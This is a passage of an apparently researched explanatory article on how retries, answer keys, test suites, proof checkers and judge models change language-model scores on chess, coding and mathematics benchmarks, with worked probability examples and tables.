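If each of Qwen2.5-72B's attempts had failed independently, its average of 0.265 failures per turn would imply a 21% failure rate per attempt, and ten failures in a row would occur about once in six million turns. They actually occurred in roughly one game in 15. Claude 3.5 Haiku made only 0.017 illegal moves per turn, one fifteenth as many, yet it forfeited 5.3% of its games. If its games lasted about 30 turns, the runs of ten that lost those games would account for nearly all its illegal moves. Such a model almost always moves legally,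 but once it gets a position wrong it tends to keep getting it wrong, so more retries help little.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Kimi K2's trouble after the opening suggests that models follow the rules less reliably in positions unlike those in their training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with three sets of 500 positions. The familiar set contains openings that each occur at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of games between strong players. For the intermediate set, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and kept only positions missing from the database. For the unfamiliar set, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

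Each model received every position once, in FEN, without a list of legal moves or a second attempt. Stockfish then measured how much the chosen move worsened the model's position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, up to a maximum of 1,000. An illegal move counted as a loss of the full 1,000. Pleiss and colleagues justify this by saying that an illegal move loses the game at once under the rules of chess. Under the rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, though, a player normally loses only on the second illegal move.

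Illegal moves rose steeply from set to set. Gemini 3 Flash made them in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of intermediate ones and 51.6% of unfamiliar ones. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 2.2% to 17.0% to 72.0%. Both ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these rates are no guide to what the same models do when they have time to think. For GPT-5, Pleiss and colleagues tested two levels of reasoning effort and scored the moves both ways, with illegal moves penalised and with them left out:

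| GPT-5 | Legal moves | Average loss, illegal moves count 1,000 | Average loss, legal moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal effort, familiar | 97.0% | 56 | 26 |
| Minimal effort, intermediate | 79.0% | 441 | 292 |
| Minimal effort, unfamiliar | 35.0% | 838 | 537 |
| Moderate effort, familiar | 100.0% | 9 | 9 |
| Moderate effort, intermediate | 100.0% | 70 | 70 |
| Moderate effort, unfamiliar | 87.6% | 287 | 186 |

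At minimal effort, over half of GPT-5's loss in familiar positions came from the 3% of its moves that were illegal, so leaving them out roughly halves the measured loss. In unfamiliar positions, the penalty for illegal moves accounted for 650 of the 838 centipawns lost, but the legal moves also lost more than the value of a rook on average.

Filtering illegal moves makes the model try again until it has a legal move for every position, including the ones it misread, while excluding them drops those positions from the average. The last column therefore probably makes GPT-5 look better than a harness that allowed retries would, because a legal move in a misread position can still be bad. In one of the paper's examples, White was in check, and GPT-5 at minimal effort ignored the check and played an illegal move. At moderate effort it noticed the check and found a legal move, but that move lost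 992 centipawns, nearly as much as the penalty.

The penalty for illegal moves also affects one of the paper's conclusions. Pleiss and colleagues report that reasoning helped everywhere but widened the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions, with the ratio of losses rising from about 16 to about 25. In a second analysis, which read the moves in a different notation and produced the figures in the table, the ratio rises from 15 to 31. With illegal moves left out, it is about 20 at both levels of effort. The widening therefore seems to come from how the study scored illegal moves, since GPT-5 at moderate effort made none in familiar positions.

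The comparison with random play has a similar problem. With the penalty, GPT-5 at minimal effort did worse than a random player in unfamiliar positions, but the random player chose only from legal moves, while the model had no such filter. The legal-only scores are fairer to the model, and they still show it doing no better than random play in unfamiliar positions. In familiar positions, it did about four times better.

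Formatting failures counted as illegal moves, which complicates the link between unfamiliarity and rule-breaking. These failures were rare for most models but made up 14.4% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers. Anthropic's interface requires a limit on answer length, which the researchers set at 1,024 tokens, and Claude reached it in 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions. Each time, it had begun to reason in plain text although the prompt asked for only the answer. Without the cut-off answers, its illegal-move rate in unfamiliar positions falls from 72.0% to 54.3%. That is still high, and the remaining positions may be easier than the ones removed.

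Random placement also often puts the king in check, meaning it is under attack and the only legal moves are those that end the attack. The side to move was in check in 54.0% of unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of familiar ones. Depending on the model, positions in check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar set. The lowest illegal-move rate any model achieved there was 21.9% in check and 0.9% otherwise, so the best model mostly failed by not noticing or answering a check. Weaker models got worse even without check. GPT-4o's illegal-move rate in such positions rose from 32.7% in the intermediate set to 51.7% in the unfamiliar one.

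### One retry in a 40-move game

By late 2026 the best models rarely broke the rules in ordinary games. *ChessArena* found that no language model won a game against Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs and plays at about the average level on Lichess, but the late-2026 leaderboard had about 20 language-model entries above Maia-1100. The highest was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a rating of 2243 and made a legal move on 99.8% of first attempts over 13 games. The legal-move rate was 99.5% over 61 games for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, and 98.2% over 11 games for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

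A model could follow the rules and still play weakly. GPT-5 at medium effort made no illegal first attempts in 22 games but was rated only 1085, while Claude Fable 5.2 made a few and was rated 1867.

If a model's first attempt at a move is legal 98.2% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of 40 legal first attempts in a row is 0.982^40, or 48%, so about half of all 40-move games would contain an illegal move. How many of those games the model forfeits depends on the retry rule. On the leaderboard, a second illegal move forfeits the game, but the published wording could mean a second one in the same turn or a second one in the whole game, which is FIDE's rule.

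If the retry is for a single turn, the model forfeits when it fails twice in that turn. The chance of this is 0.018², or 0.03%, per turn and about 1.3% over 40 turns. If the second illegal move of the game forfeits, the model survives a game with no failures or exactly one. With p for the chance of a legal attempt, the chance of survival is

p^40 + 40 × (1 − p) × p^40

The second term accounts for the one failure happening on any of the 40 turns and for the retry succeeding. For p = 98.2%, the two terms are 48% and 35%, so the model forfeits about 17% of its games. The table compares this with a model at GPT-6 Astra's rate and with a much less reliable one. Several models from 2024 and 2025 made legal moves about 80% of the time on the leaderboard.

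| Share of 40-move games forfeited | 80% legal | 98.2% legal | 99.5% legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First illegal move forfeits | over 99.9% | 52% | 18% |
| Second in the game forfeits | 99.9% | 17% | 2% |
| Second in the same turn forfeits | 80% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Fourth in the same turn forfeits | 6% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The rule for handling illegal moves determines whether the least reliable model can play chess at all, but a model like GPT-6 Astra gets nearly the same result under any rule that allows a retry.

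The streaks in *SPIN-Bench* make the assumption of independence doubtful. If failures cluster within a turn, a retry saves fewer games than the table implies, although telling the model that its move was illegal may help. If failures instead cluster in a few difficult games, more than 48% of games will be free of them. The 98.2% figure is also uncertain. If Claude Fable 5.2's 11 games averaged 40 moves, the figure is based on about eight illegal moves, and the true share of games without any could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly three quarters.

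### Online sites filter human moves too

Penalizing a model for illegal moves may seem unfair, because people on chess sites cannot make them. On Lichess or Chess.com, a piece dropped on an illegal square goes back, and the player loses only a little time. The sites can also mark the squares that a selected piece can reach, which amounts to a list of legal moves. Human online ratings therefore come from games in which illegal moves are screened out. The same is true of the ratings of the chess programs that researchers use to place models on the human scale, since these programs generate only legal moves.

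This is a good argument for filtering a model's moves when comparing it with online players. A harness that rejects an illegal move and prompts the model again approximates the conditions under which those players earned their ratings. A harness that makes the model forfeit after two illegal moves is stricter than Lichess is with its users.

But, as the filter formula implies, the filter helps a player who often tries illegal moves much more than one who rarely does. Experienced people probably try very few, though there is little direct evidence. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time when judging checks, even in an unfamiliar notation. That task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a scrambled board, and Pleiss and colleagues did not test human players on their positions.

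The difference matters when someone applies an online rating to a setting without a filter. The leaderboard does this when it uses survey data from human players to convert Lichess ratings into estimated FIDE ratings, which people earn at a physical board where nothing blocks an illegal move. It estimates Claude Fable 5.2's FIDE rating at about 1652. If the model forfeits a game on its second illegal move overall, that estimate already accounts for losses under FIDE's rule. If it forfeits only after two failures in the same turn, the estimate leaves out forfeits that would occur in about one 40-move game in six, assuming a 98.2% legal-move rate and independent failures.

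## How do verifiers change scores in coding, mathematics and reasoning tests?

The chess filters checked only whether a move was legal. In coding, mathematics and reasoning tests, the verifier usually judges whether an answer is right, and how much it raises the score depends on the information it uses. In one early line of research, the verifier used the answer key.

### Self-correction with the answer key

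In 2023 several groups reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. The model answered a question, wrote a review of its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt. Two of these methods, RCI and Reflexion, also used the answer key to decide when to stop. The harness kept a correct answer and asked for another review after a wrong one.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues measured how much the answer key contributed to scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They ran up to two rounds of review with the key, and then two rounds without it, in which the model decided whether to change its answer.

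| | First answer | Reviewed, with key | Reviewed, without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If a test harness uses the answer key to send only wrong answers back to the model for revision, the score cannot fall. Without the key, the model also reviews its right answers and can change them to wrong ones. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 did this more often than it corrected a mistake.

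Random guessing would have produced most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA. Each question has five options, and the model first got 24.2% of the questions wrong. Two more guesses at random among the untried options would have corrected half of those answers and raised the score to 87.9%, compared with the measured 89.7%.

GSM8K answers are numbers, so random guessing doesn't work, but the model could have gained as much without the answer key. Huang and colleagues also tested majority voting, in which the harness collects several answers and submits the most common one. A slightly older version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer, 82.5% with three and 85.3% with six, which is about what the newer version achieved with the answer key. Voting is also a verifier, since it chooses among outputs, but anyone using the model can apply it.

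In another self-correction study, a model wrote text that had to include a given list of concepts, and revision raised its score from 44.0 to 67.0. The gain came from an uninformative first prompt, which described the task less fully than the request for revision did. When Huang and colleagues put the full description in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

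The evidence that review lowers scores is weaker for the stronger models in the study. GPT-4-Turbo's scores fell by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1 point on CommonSenseQA. With 200 questions in each test, these drops amount to a net loss of five correct answers, which could be due to chance. The score of Llama-2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

None of these models was a reasoning model of the kind developers have released since late 2024. Developers train reasoning models, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering, and the models often check and discard results along the way. This correction happens before the first answer, so it counts towards unassisted reliability. In the chess study by Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-5 made far more legal moves in unfamiliar positions when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning does more than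 correct mistakes, so that result doesn't isolate self-correction, but it shows a large improvement without outside feedback. The 2023 results are therefore a poor guide to whether current models can find their own errors. But a harness that uses an answer key to decide when to stop will still raise the score of any model that sometimes gets a second attempt right.

### Anthropic's "high compute" scores

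Coding benchmarks offer verifiers that are weaker than an answer key but available to ordinary users. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified consists of a bug report or feature request from a real Python project and a copy of the project's code from before the change. The model writes a patch, which is an edit to that code. The grader then runs tests on the patched code, including hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. Human reviewers chose the 500 problems for clear descriptions and for tests that do not reject correct solutions.

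The project's code usually comes with older tests, which the model does see. These regression tests check that existing features still work. Anthropic used them when it announced Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Besides its standard scores, the company reported "high compute" scores from a three-step procedure:

1. The harness collects several independent attempts at each problem.
2. It discards every patch that breaks a visible regression test.
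3. An internal scoring model ranks the remaining patches, and the harness submits the best one.

The procedure raised Opus 4 from 72.5% to 79.4% and Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%. About a quarter of each model's failures disappeared.

The second step is only a modest filter by itself, because a patch that changes nothing breaks no existing feature and so passes without fixing the bug. Anthropic compares this step to the method of Agentless, a system that Xia and colleagues published in 2024. Agentless follows a fixed sequence of locating the relevant code, generating several patches and using the project's tests to choose among them. It also has a model write tests that reproduce the reported bug, and these can catch a patch that does nothing. Anthropic's procedure relies on the scoring model to catch such patches instead.

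Anthropic described all three steps in its announcement, said that the procedure used no information from the hidden tests, and quoted the standard scores in the main text. Working without the hidden tests matters most, because it means that a company with the same scoring model could get the same benefit on its own code. But the announcement does not state the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether the extra seven points took four attempts per problem or four hundred, or what they would cost to reproduce. It also does not explain how the scoring model was built or how often it chose badly.

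Even the standard scores involve some checking, because the model had a tool for running commands and could use it to run the visible tests and revise its patch before submitting it. Users can get this help too by giving a coding agent the same tool.

### Finding a right answer and choosing it

Coverage, or pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. A user receives only the attempt that the harness submits, so the share of problems solved for the user can be much lower.

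Brown and colleagues made coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, prominent in 2024. They tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of problems that each require changes to only one file. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt, and at least one of 250 attempts succeeded on 56%. Brown and colleagues describe the 56% as exceeding the best published single-attempt score at the time, which was 43%. But the benchmark's own tests identified the successful attempts. A developer with a new bug has no such tests and would have 250 patches without knowing which ones worked.

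The same caution applies to the cost comparison. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The DeepSeek model is better value only if the user can recognise a correct attempt.

Some of the same researchers then built *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a system that had to choose among its own solutions. It generated ten patches for each problem in SWE-bench Verified, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Along with each patch, the model wrote a test meant to reproduce the bug, and it revised both after seeing the results. The system ran all ten tests on every patch and kept the three patches that passed the most. The model then wrote more tests to distinguish between these three and picked one.

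At least one of the ten patches was correct on 69.8% of the problems, and the selected patch was correct on 57.4%. Choosing at random would have scored 45.8%, so the selection method achieved about half of the possible gain over chance. Testing was essential to this result. When a model chose among all ten patches by reading them, it did worse than choosing by the number of tests passed.

Ehrlich and colleagues also pooled their selected patches with those of the four systems then at the top of the leaderboard. The table sets both results beside Anthropic's:

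| SWE-bench Verified | One attempt | Selected attempt | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMonkeys, ten patches | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| Five systems, one patch each | 60.9% | 66.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4, "high compute" | 72.5% | 79.4% | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4, "high compute" | 72.7% | 80.2% | not stated |

In the first two rows, "one attempt" means a patch picked at random. For the pool of five systems, a fairer baseline is the best single system, which scored 62.8%. Selection added 3.4 points to that score, while perfect selection would have added 18.

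The missing figures make Anthropic's results hard to interpret. If its scoring model recovered half of the possible gain, as CodeMonkeys did, then Opus 4 produced at least one right patch on about 86% of the problems, and a better scoring model would raise the score considerably. If the scoring model was nearly perfect, Opus 4 produced a right patch on about 80% of them, and only a better coding model would raise the score considerably.

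More attempts do not necessarily raise the selected score by much. Brown and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 128 problems from MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. They selected answers using majority voting and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. When they increased the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best selected score rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The harness therefore had a right answer among its attempts for about 20 more problems, but submitted a right answer for only about one more.

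One would expect this from voting. If a problem counts toward coverage only after the hundredth attempt, right answers to it are rare, and a rare answer loses the vote. A reward model has to pick out one right answer among thousands of wrong ones, some of which look convincing.

Coverage can also count lucky guesses as successes when a test checks only the final answer. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems on a single attempt but reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts. On competitive programming problems, every Pythia model, including some up to 75 times larger, scored zero even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Another likely reason is that many MATH answers are short numbers, which a model can produce by accident in 10,000 attempts, while it would almost never write a working program by accident.

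### Why a proof checker is close to an oracle

A proof checker examines every step of an argument, so a model can't pass by guessing the final answer. Lean, the most widely used proof checker for current mathematics, is a programming language in which people or models write both a theorem and its proof as code. It accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked. Submitting thousands of failed proofs does not make Lean more likely to accept a false theorem.

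Proof checkers are slightly less reliable than a true oracle. A checker can contain a bug, and a proof can rely on an extra assumption that its readers overlook. A more common risk is an error in translating the problem from ordinary mathematical language into a formal statement. If the formal statement is easier than the original problem, or subtly different from it, Lean will correctly confirm a proof of the wrong statement. Someone who understands the problem still has to compare the formal statement with the original.

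With a proof checker, the harness can submit whichever proof passes. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given enough attempts at problems stated in Lean, outperformed a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4o. Unlike the 56% score on SWE-bench Lite, this gain is available to a user who doesn't have the solution, because checking a proof requires only the formal statement of the problem.

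### OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to release more Lean versions of the proofs as they became available. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

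The results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) are real discoveries. They include a faster method for multiplying large matrices and a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the Euclidean plane so that points exactly one unit apart always differ in colour. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the results, but argued in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do "all sorts of new things" with them. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues, and most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement.

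A valid proof establishes a theorem whether it was found on the first attempt or the thousandth, so the usual worry about inflated scores does not apply to the discoveries themselves.

It does apply to claims about how often the model succeeds. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reported that OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model made progress on 372 of them, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI described 63% of the 372, about 234 problems, as fully solved, which is 5.9% of all the problems it gave the model. If a mathematician gives the model one open problem similar to those on OpenAI's list, the chance that it makes no publishable progress is therefore about nine in ten.

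The choice of problems matters as much as their number. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Unless the two sets of problems were equally hard, the difference is weak evidence about the model.

Part of the release also depends on weaker checks than Lean. OpenAI chose which of roughly 4,000 problems had yielded results worth publishing, and more than half of the results had no complete formal proof to support that choice. According to the accompanying notes, "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed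 repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. The three withdrawals are a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but they reflect only errors found within days.

Lean's role while the model was working is less clear. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had worked iteratively. If Lean only confirmed finished proofs, it acted as a grader, though it may also have influenced which proofs OpenAI published. If the model revised its proofs in response to Lean's error messages, Lean was a verifier, and the 9.3% is a result for the model and Lean together.

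Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that, by OpenAI's account, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This suggests that people did not usually guide the model from one attempt to the next, but it doesn't rule out that the agent ran Lean during its work or that OpenAI ran the same prompt several times.

Marcus also complained that the failure rate was unknown. The figure of 4,000 problems largely resolves that complaint and improves on OpenAI's previous practice. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof that the model wrote after finding the argument. The computation for each solution would have cost customers roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems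 it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

Including failed attempts could raise the cost of a discovery considerably. If the August model had succeeded as rarely as the October one, and each failure had cost as much as a success, the ten solutions would have taken about 108 problems and $215,000, or $21,500 each. In October, the average result used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. If failures used as much computation as successes, each result took about 32 hours once the unsuccessful problems are included.

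## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes?

With an oracle verifier, a harness can retry any number of times without submitting a wrong answer. Most verifiers are less reliable. If a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, extra attempts raise the score only up to a ceiling.

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (the true-pass rate), and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-pass rate). On each attempt, the verifier accepts a right answer with probability tp and a wrong one with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

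tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 30% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7), or about 90%. If the model is right 5% of the time, the share is about 51%. The share is lower for the weaker model because it produces many more wrong answers for every right one.

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Each fresh attempt at a task has the same chances as the first, so an answer accepted on the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to be right than one accepted on the first. More attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. If s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it accepts a given attempt, the chance of submitting a right answer within n attempts is

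(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the same formula applies when the harness collects all n answers first and submits a random one from those accepted. For the two models above, it gives:

| Attempts allowed | Model right 30%: accepted | Model right 30%: right | Model right 5%: accepted | Model right 5%: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
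| 5 | 87% | 78% | 40% | 21% |
| 10 | 98% | 88% | 64% | 33% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 51% |

An oracle would have taken the weaker model to 99% in 100 attempts.

False rejections also lower the ceiling if the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. Otherwise, they only increase the number of attempts needed. If the verifier in the example rejected half of all right answers, the weaker model's ceiling would fall from 51% to 34%.

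When there is only one attempt, a verifier can't raise the score, and it lowers the score whenever it rejects a correct answer. Iyengar shows this with a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 32.5% of the problems in one attempt, but only 25.1% when a model first screened its patches, because the harness had nothing to submit in place of the correct patches the model rejected. Someone who would rather have no patch than a wrong one might still want the screening.

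### Measuring the ceiling with better tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on real models by using the original HumanEval tests as the verifier and the extended HumanEval+ tests as a stricter grader. HumanEval is the set of 164 short programming problems on which OpenAI tested Codex, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same problems. For each model, the researchers used at least 200 programs per problem. They repeated the experiment with 50 programs per problem on MBPP+, another set of simple programming tasks.

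Most of the false passes were programs with ordinary bugs. For example, one problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, and one program returned them but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For some models, accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so those models could not match GPT-4o however many times they retried. Much of the difference came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in this part of the analysis, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were right.

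### When a wrong answer costs something

Benchmarks usually score a wrong answer the same as no answer. In practice a wrong answer is often worse, since a bug that passes the tests may reach users. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a reward of 1 for accepting a correct program, 0 for accepting no program, and a penalty for accepting a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show, even though they treated computation as free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all.

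Extra attempts become harmful because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves most easy tasks early, so the later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. The paper's simplified version of Llama 3.1 8B makes this concrete. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time, while the rest are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer and 25% of wrong ones. Working through the first three attempts gives:

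| Attempt | Accepts a right answer | Accepts a wrong answer | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| Second | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| Third | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |

The first two columns of percentages are shares of all tasks. After the first attempt, 83% of the unanswered tasks are hard. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the harness should stop after two attempts. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does more than about five times as much, even the first attempt is not worth making.

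The best limit on the number of attempts varied a lot between real models. When errors did little harm, Code Llama and Cohere's Command models could usefully make many more attempts than Llama 3.1 70B. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

### Do newer models fool the tests less?

The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it applies to new and old models alike, provided each attempt starts fresh and some wrong answers pass the verifier. The measurements are more dated, since GPT-4o was the strongest model in the study and HumanEval would be easy for today's leading models.

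Iyengar's paper, from October 2026, is the closest thing to a replication, but it reuses Stroebl and colleagues' programs and adds programs by other models from 2024, so it cannot show how newer models behave. Iyengar also found that among 17 models on HumanEval+, the stronger ones had higher false-pass rates, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, which at first seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues' results.

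Iyengar presents this as confirming the earlier finding, but the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted answers that are wrong, while Iyengar reports the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A stronger model can do worse on Iyengar's measure and better on the other. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10% of the time (invented figures). With Iyengar's false-pass rates, about 3% of the strong model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's share is lower because it makes far fewer errors, even though they are harder to catch.

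*Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 models as verifiers with 15 as writers, suggests why strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. Strong models more often make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks sound. The study used models as verifiers, but a small set of unit tests would similarly miss a program that fails only in one unusual case.

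Verifier mistakes matter most on tasks that even a strong model rarely solves. If a model solves a task only 5% of the time and 31% of its wrong answers pass, only about 15% of its accepted answers are right. A verifier that looked reliable on an older model's errors may do much worse on a newer model's. For this reason, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure a verifier's false-pass rate on errors from the model it will check.

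Adding a second verifier helps only if it catches different errors. Two independent verifiers with 5% false-pass rates would both accept only 0.25% of wrong answers, which would raise the weaker model's ceiling in the first example from 51% to 95%. If both miss the same errors, the ceiling stays at 51%. Iyengar studied eight models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict made almost no difference on MATH-500, but it added between 1.2 and 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, depending on the number of answers to choose from.

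### When the same tests select and grade

Stroebl and colleagues could see the false passes only because their grader was stricter than their verifier. If they had graded with the original tests, every accepted program would have counted as right, and the reported scores would be those in the "accepted" column of the first table above. The model that is right 5% of the time would score 64% with ten attempts and 100% with a hundred, instead of the true 33% and 51%. Faulty tests also inflate single-attempt scores, but only from 5% to 10% in this example.

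Some studies use this arrangement deliberately. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares verifiers of different strengths on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Its strongest verifier runs all the public and private tests, the same tests that decide whether a program is correct. The paper discloses this, and the condition is useful as an upper limit, but it cannot show when an incorrect program passes the tests. Anthropic's "high compute" procedure for SWE-bench avoided the problem by selecting solutions with visible tests and grading them with hidden ones.

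Hidden tests can be faulty too. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench problems. The researchers ran these on the developers' own fixes and on coding agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault.

In one case, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only an x value was missing, which is common in real data.

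Yu and colleagues found 36 problems with insufficient tests across SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Of the patches that had passed on those problems, 28.4% were wrong in Lite and 15.7% in Verified. They also found faults in the program that reads the test results. Together, the insufficient tests and the faults in this program had caused 345 wrong patches to be marked as passing.

These errors changed scores only slightly on the December 2024 leaderboards. The 169 wrong patches in Verified came from 45 agents, so the average agent lost fewer than four of its 500 problems, or about 0.8 percentage points. The top score fell from 55% to 53.6%. Rankings changed more because many agents had similar scores. In Verified, 11 of the 45 agents moved, as did 18 of the 44 in Lite. These are minimum estimates, since the method can only examine problems that at least one agent had apparently solved.

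These tests could distort scores more when a harness retries against them. Brown and colleagues reported 56% on SWE-bench Lite, counting a problem as solved if any of 250 patches passed. When a problem has weak tests, 250 patches are much more likely to include a false pass than one is. Yu and colleagues identified 23 Lite problems with insufficient tests, which could account for at most 7.7 points of that score. The inflation from these problems is likely smaller, because some of them probably also had correct patches. Other weak tests may remain undiscovered, however.

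### When the verifier is a model that ranks answers

Many tasks have no tests, so the harness asks a model to score the candidates and submits the highest-scoring one. Evaluators often check the judge model by measuring the correlation between its scores and a trusted set of scores, where a correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be misleading.

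The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data. But choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21.0% of the gain that always choosing the best response would give over choosing at random. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

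The correlation was misleading because it combined the judge's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones with its ability to compare responses to the same question. Suppose a judge gives 90 to every response to an easy question and 50 to every response to a hard one. Its scores may correlate well with quality across the dataset, but they are useless for choosing between responses to the same question. In Landesberg's data, most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and the harness had to break ties at random.

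The 21% figure varies with the judge. On a sample of 500 prompts, five other models captured between 18.6% (Llama-3.3-70B) and 69.4% (GPT-5.2) of the possible gain. In a separate test on mathematics problems, where each answer was either right or wrong, the figure was about 30%. The CodeMonkeys system captured about half of the possible gain on SWE-bench Verified, but it could run tests on its candidates.

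Asking the judge to compare two responses directly, instead of scoring each separately, helped in one test but not in another. With two candidates, it raised GPT-5's share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%, although some pairs included a deliberately bad response. With four candidates and every pair compared, it achieved 68.6%, against 79.8% for separate scoring. The four-candidate test had only 40 prompts, and the large difference between GPT-5's separate-scoring results in the two tests (21.1% and 79.8%) suggests that these percentages depend heavily on the prompts, responses and reference scores used.

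### When the model can see the tests

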